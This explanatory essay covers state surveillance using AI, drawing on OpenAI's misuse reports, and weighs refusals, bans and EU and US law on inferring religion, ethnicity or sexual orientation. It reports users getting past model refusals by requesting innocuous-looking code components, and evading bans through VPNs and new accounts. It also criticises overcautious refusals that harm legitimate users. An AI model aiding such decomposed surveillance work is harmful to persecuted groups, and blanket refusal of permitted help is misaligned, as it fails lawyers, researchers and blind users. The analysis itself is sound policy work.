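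OpenAI has published several cases of surveillance. The first, in *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), involved a group of users, probably in China, who used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for a tool that monitored social media. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to attend protests about human rights in China and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also used ChatGPT to translate announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities.

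OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) described a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. OpenAI banned the user but could not confirm what technology the system would use or whether any Chinese agency had used such a system. The user had asked only for a general proposal, not for help building anything, and OpenAI does not mention a refusal.

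The proposal didn't define "Uyghur-related". The police can look up who is Uyghur, but the term could also cover relatives, friends or business partners of Uyghurs, and the police might have to infer who they are from travel or contacts.

OpenAI also banned a user who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said the work was for a government client, but OpenAI could not verify this. Another user asked ChatGPT to name the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, but it returned only public information, which did not identify them.

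OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports described efforts to profile and silence dissidents, and mentioned that police had questioned a young woman in China whom they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

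In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported a ban on accounts that had asked ChatGPT to outline a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media. The system would collect their "harmful" posts, analyse their videos and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but offered no ideas for collecting it. Even this partial answer could have helped build the system, which would need to store the data it collected.

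The bans OpenAI announced later in the year concerned influence operations. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered a Russian operation in August, and *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) covered one Russian and one Iranian operation in October.

OpenAI does not report that anyone in these surveillance cases used ChatGPT itself to infer an individual's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Most of the users revealed their projects by describing them in plain language, often because they wanted help with paperwork. A more careful user who pasted in posts and asked neutral questions about them would be harder to notice. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish and calls them a limited snapshot, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such abuse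 is.

### Why refusals have limits

Profiling someone can involve many tasks that look harmless separately, such as translating a post, summarising an account or sorting a spreadsheet. Lermen and colleagues made this point about deanonymisation, and OpenAI has seen it happen with malware. When its models refused to write plainly malicious code, a Russian-speaking user asked for ordinary-looking components instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. A company is more likely to notice the purpose if it reviews all of an account's requests together, unless the user spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' models.

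Companies also can't monitor or ban people who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, carried out every face edit that Datta and colleagues requested. The model named most often in the protest-monitoring tool's code was a small version of Llama, running locally, and OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the tool. In the 2026 case, the user claimed that police teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

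Refusals therefore do little against a state with its own engineers. They are more useful against a vigilante group or a hostile relative, who may have only a phone and a chatbot. This advantage is shrinking because small models that run on a home computer keep getting better and easier to use.

Bans have similar weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, but the Chinese users it caught in 2026 used VPNs, which hide a user's location. A banned user can also open a new account, though this takes some time. Still, the investigation behind a ban can inform the public. Most of what OpenAI knows about the campaign against Takaichi came from reports that the user had asked ChatGPT to edit. If the user had left for good after the first refusal, the company would have learned much less.

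### The cost of refusing too much

Many people have good reasons to ask a model to infer sensitive attributes. An asylum lawyer might ask whether a client's old posts could lead police in his home country to think he is gay, since that perception can support an asylum claim even if it is mistaken. An apostate might ask what a hostile reader could infer from their own posts before deciding which to delete. Adversarial anonymisation also starts by inferring attributes from a text, so a model that always refuses to do this can't be used for it.

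Read literally, OpenAI's rule forbids all of these uses. Its rules on face databases and people's likenesses make exceptions for consent, but its rule on inferring sensitive attributes does not. OpenAI probably doesn't intend to stop people from checking their own posts, since the rule appears in a passage about the privacy of others, but an explicit exception would help. Anthropic already exempts analysis that people have agreed to, which should cover both the apostate and the lawyer's client. It also allows models to recommend decisions on asylum claims if a qualified person reviews each one and the applicant knows AI was involved.

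Researchers face a similar problem because OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" but, elsewhere in the same policy, allows research and the evaluation of models. A study like the one by Datta and colleagues could arguably fall under either rule. If researchers avoid such studies because they fear losing their accounts, persecutors will still use the models, and outsiders will know less about what the models reveal.

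Blunt refusals can also make a product worse for the people they are meant to protect. Datta and colleagues found that OpenAI's model refused requests containing the word "gay" more often than those containing "straight". A model that avoids the subject altogether is of little use to someone who needs advice about coming out.

GPT-4V's early restrictions had a similar drawback. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* reports that 20% of a sample of prompts from July and August 2023 asked for general explanations or descriptions of an image, including who was in it. But The Decoder reported that the image feature had stopped describing people and was blurring their faces. This prevented some misuse but made the feature less helpful to blind people who wanted to know who was in a picture.

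A better policy would depend on whose data it is and how many people it concerns. A model can help someone examine their own posts but refuse to guess the religion of everyone on a list of strangers. Users can lie about whose posts they paste in, so someone who wants to expose a relative could still get an answer. But a user who tells this lie about a thousand people leaves a pattern that the company can detect.

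Stricter checks on users also carry a risk. Anthropic asks some flagged users for a government ID and a selfie, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. An outside company, Persona, turns the selfie into a face template and compares it with the ID. This makes it harder for a banned police officer to return under another name, but a gay user in a country that criminalises homosexuality may have to link their passport and face to an account full of private conversations.

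## What the law forbids

European data protection law protects some sensitive personal data, which lawyers call special category data, more strictly than other personal data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data "revealing" someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The article doesn't mention inference, so for several years it was unclear whether it covered attributes inferred from other data.

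### Two rulings on inferred attributes

In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner counted as processing special category data, because readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation from it (case C-184/20). A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the partner's name. The form had no question about sexual orientation. The case involved a director who refused to file a declaration.

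The second ruling, in July 2023, concerned Meta (case C-252/21). Germany's competition authority had forbidden the company to combine Facebook accounts with data about users' visits to other websites and apps without their consent. The court held that collecting and linking such data falls under Article 9 if it can reveal a sensitive attribute, as a visit to a gay dating site can. This applies even if the conclusion is wrong or the company did not want to draw it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, also accepts that inferences can be special category data.

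This approach suits the problem of persecution because a false label can be as dangerous as a true one. By this standard, the "Homosexuality" label that Facebook gave a Spanish researcher was special category data whether or not it was accurate. But a surname can reveal ethnicity and a postcode can hint at religion, so a literal reading would bring almost every customer list under Article 9. The court has not set a clear threshold for how strong the link between the data and the sensitive attribute must be.

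Regulators have acted where data is obviously linked to a sensitive attribute. In 2021 Norway, which also applies the GDPR, fined Grindr 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million) for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. The regulator reasoned that merely using the app indicates someone's sexual orientation. In 2026 a Microsoft subsidiary received a record fine over sensitive Grindr data, according to a headline on the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org.

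### A right to reasonable inferences

Before these rulings, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford University argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that people had much weaker rights over conclusions about them than over data they had supplied. They proposed a new duty for "high-risk" inferences, meaning ones that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain:

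- why the data is an acceptable basis for it
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

One objection is that "acceptable" is vague and the company would write its own justification. Another is that explaining a method could expose trade secrets, an obstacle Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss. Companies can also say that the GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, and the two rulings have since closed part of the gap for sensitive attributes.

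The reliability test would rule out crude guesses, but a reliable list of apostates is more dangerous than an unreliable one, so protection from persecution would depend mostly on the other two tests. The right to challenge an inference is also awkward to use. A man whom a company has labelled as gay can correct a wrong label by discussing his sexuality with the company, but if the label is right, he can only lie or draw attention to himself.

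### The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is stricter than the GDPR about faces, voices and other bodily data. Article 5(1)(g) bans certain systems outright, even if people consent. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the ban into five conditions, all of which must hold:

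1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system performs biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to groups on the basis of bodily data.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. It does so to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life.

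The table applies these conditions to five cases, assuming that someone uses the system in the EU and that no exception applies.

| Inference | Deciding condition | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Religion from a face | All five hold | Yes |
| Race from a voice | All five hold | Yes |
| Sexual orientation from social media text | 2 and 4 fail | No |
| Ethnicity of a crowd, estimated face by face | 5 holds if "race" includes ethnicity | Probably |
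| Ethnicity of a crowd, estimated only as a whole | 3 fails | No |

The Commission's examples of banned systems include ones that "claim" to infer religion from a face or race from a voice, so a vendor probably can't escape the ban by arguing that its product doesn't work.

The third inference falls outside the ban because posts are not biometric data. If someone infers a user's sexual orientation from photographs of their face on the same account, the ban applies. The Commission also excludes categorisation by clothes or accessories, such as scarves and crosses. Software that searches a crowd for headscarves would therefore fall outside Article 5(1)(g), although it could find many Muslim women more reliably than a face classifier.

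Whether the ban covers estimates about a crowd depends on how the system works. The Commission lists "attribute estimation", which includes estimating ethnicity from faces to count people by demographic group, as an example of categorising people individually. The Future of Privacy Forum appears to treat it as categorising a group, which would put it outside the ban, but the Commission's text is fairly clear. The fifth condition is less certain, because Article 5(1)(g) mentions only "race", whereas Article 9 of the GDPR mentions "racial or ethnic origin". A court would probably treat Uyghur detection as inferring race, but the Commission advises interpreting the bans narrowly.

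A vendor could try to avoid the fifth condition by changing the label, because the Commission says that sorting people by skin or eye colour is not in itself a breach. Chinese police standards specified both "skin color" and "ethnicity", and a buyer who knows the local population can use skin colour as a proxy for ethnicity.

The bans also apply to LLMs and other general-purpose systems. The Commission expects providers of these systems to forbid banned uses in their terms and to act when they learn of misuse. Customers remain responsible for how they use the system.

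### Exceptions, dates and fines

The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Developers can therefore audit a training set for fairness by checking whether it represents all ethnic groups, and police can sort images of child abuse to identify victims. But the exemption also lets someone label thousands of faces by ethnicity, which produces the data needed to train an ethnicity classifier, though using that classifier on people in the street would still be illegal.

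The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the user, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency can be exempt, but ordinary police work is not. A product sold for both police and national security use must comply. But the Court of Justice counts preventing terrorism as national security, and the police in Hangzhou called their project to monitor Uyghur students counter-terrorism. A European government could make the same argument. The law professor Douwe Korff sees no basis for the exemption, according to *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a summary of his paper by the law firm Lawgent.

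People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under the Act, but the Commission does not count criminal activity as purely personal. A vigilante who uses a face classifier to choose whom to assault would therefore break the ban, though prosecutors would care far more about the assault.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on fines since 2 August 2025. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much its authorities can be fined, so a police force that broke the ban might not be fined. Anyone can complain to the national regulator, but no fines under Article 5(1)(g) appear to have been made public so far.

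Systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive attributes, but aren't covered by the ban, count as "high-risk" and must meet requirements such as human oversight. The EU postponed those requirements in 2026, and they now start on 2 December 2027.

### The Digital Omnibus

The postponement is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. The part that changes the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. That part also lets more companies use sensitive data to look for bias in their systems, if strictly necessary.

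The part that would change the GDPR is not yet law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides cannot negotiate until it does. Its political groups still disagreed widely in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

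The change most relevant to sensitive attributes is a new exception to Article 9 for AI training. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate out the sensitive items, Article 9's prohibition applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Any collection of web pages large enough to train an LLM will contain posts about people's faith or sexuality, so on a strict reading, training an LLM on the open web may be illegal.

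Under the member states' text, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies may not collect sensitive data on purpose, and any that remains in a training set must be there incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, explained that deletion could take disproportionate effort if a model had memorised the data and would have to be re-engineered.

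Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, defends the exception because collecting some sensitive data is effectively unavoidable at the scale of the web. A law that nobody can follow also gives regulators little guidance on whom to pursue. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *Assessment of the first draft* that sensitive data could stay inside AI systems despite the safeguards.

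Companies can avoid collecting some sensitive data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) suggest filtering out certain categories of data and skipping websites that by their nature contain them. A company could leave out a forum for ex-Muslims, for example, but it would still collect remarks about religion scattered across cookery blogs and football forums.

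The exception probably matters less for attribute inference than this dispute suggests. It could increase the risk that a model repeats someone's old post about their faith, but a model doesn't need such records to infer a stranger's religion. Under the February draft, the exception also would not cover processing for which sensitive data is necessary, so a company that set out to infer users' religion could not rely on it.

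Two other changes may matter more. One would confirm that companies can use personal data for AI based on their "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. In *AI*, the privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and warns that it would cover decades-old chats and posts. Cornelißen points out that companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, and people could still object.

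The other change concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. It would not count as personal data when held by a company that can't identify the people behind it. That exemption becomes harder to qualify for as identification gets cheaper. LLM agents have already identified pseudonymous forum users for a few dollars each, so data that a company can't trace to anyone today may be easy to trace next year.

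### American law and export controls

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR or of Article 5(1)(g), but some states have their own rules. Colorado treats inferences about religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation as sensitive and generally requires consent for them, and Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their face data without permission. These laws mainly apply to businesses. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company, but agencies have argued that they can buy similar data from brokers without one.

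American export controls target foreign persecution more directly. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and several other Chinese companies on its Entity List, citing the repression of Uyghurs. Exporters need a licence to sell them American technology.

The limited evidence available suggests that the controls have had little effect. Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the controls, and revenue is weak evidence of how many people the police can track. Purchasing records are better evidence. C4ADS (2026) found government documents from 2024 and 2025 that refer to American and Taiwanese technology in data centre projects across Xinjiang, though the documents don't prove that the technology was delivered.

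Financial sanctions have similar gaps. The US Treasury has sanctioned state-owned China Telecom, but its Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centres and has contracts with a sanctioned paramilitary organisation. C4ADS recommends adding China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List, checking where sensitive exports end up, and clarifying the liability of exporters whose hardware reaches military or intelligence users. Checks after delivery would be hard in Xinjiang, where the authorities control access.

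The EU's AI Act doesn't seem to stop a European company from building an ethnicity classifier and selling it only to a police force outside the EU, because the Act applies to systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. An EU export regulation from 2021 partly fills this gap. Exporters who know that a surveillance product is intended for internal repression must tell their government, which can require a licence. But this duty may not apply to a company that avoids asking what its customer plans to do.

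### Corporate liability

Victims can sometimes sue a supplier or data holder in its home country. Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao, and in 2007 it settled a lawsuit in the United States. In 2021 French judges placed Amesys, which had sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, under formal investigation for complicity in torture.

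Such cases are slow, and they come after the harm. Victims also have to connect one company's product to what happened to them, which is difficult when the police combine equipment from many suppliers and keep the records secret. The International Criminal Court can try executives but not companies, and China is not a member. The EU's 2024 directive on human rights in supply chains covers a company's suppliers much more than its customers, so it does little about how a foreign police force uses a camera.

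The threat of liability may still change what large companies sell, but it has little effect on a state-owned contractor such as CETC, whose main customer is the government that would have to enforce a judgment against it.

### When the persecutor writes the law

All these rules depend on a government willing to enforce them. A persecuting state can make the attribute a crime, order companies to hand over data and exempt its own police. Even the GDPR allows member states to create exceptions to Article 9 for "substantial public interest". The Court of Justice could rule against the law behind Hungary's Pride ban because Hungary is an EU member, but no outside court has comparable power over Iran or China.

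Other countries can still restrict what the persecutor gets from abroad. Under the GDPR, a foreign government's order is not by itself a valid reason to send that government data held in Europe. In 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access Europeans' data and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok appealed.

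This protection could also extend to people outside Europe, because the GDPR covers data that a company's European establishment handles, wherever the user lives. But companies can avoid it by reorganising. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company to its American one. Those regions include Saudi Arabia and Nigeria, where Facebook labelled users as interested in homosexuality.

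Asylum protects people rather than their data. Applicants can qualify even if their persecutors are mistaken about them, as when software has wrongly flagged someone as gay. Proving that the flag exists is hard, since a security service is unlikely to disclose it. Leaked police files and procurement records can help by showing that such a system operates in the applicant's region.

Asylum offices must also avoid making such inferences themselves. Hungary refused asylum to a Nigerian man after a psychologist's personality tests failed to confirm that he was gay. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not use such tests to assess an applicant's sexual orientation. The court relied on the right to private life and on doubts about the tests' reliability, and this reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a face classifier.

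But people can usually claim asylum only after leaving their country. In Xinjiang, checkpoints that receive the police platform's warnings can stop someone long before they reach a border.
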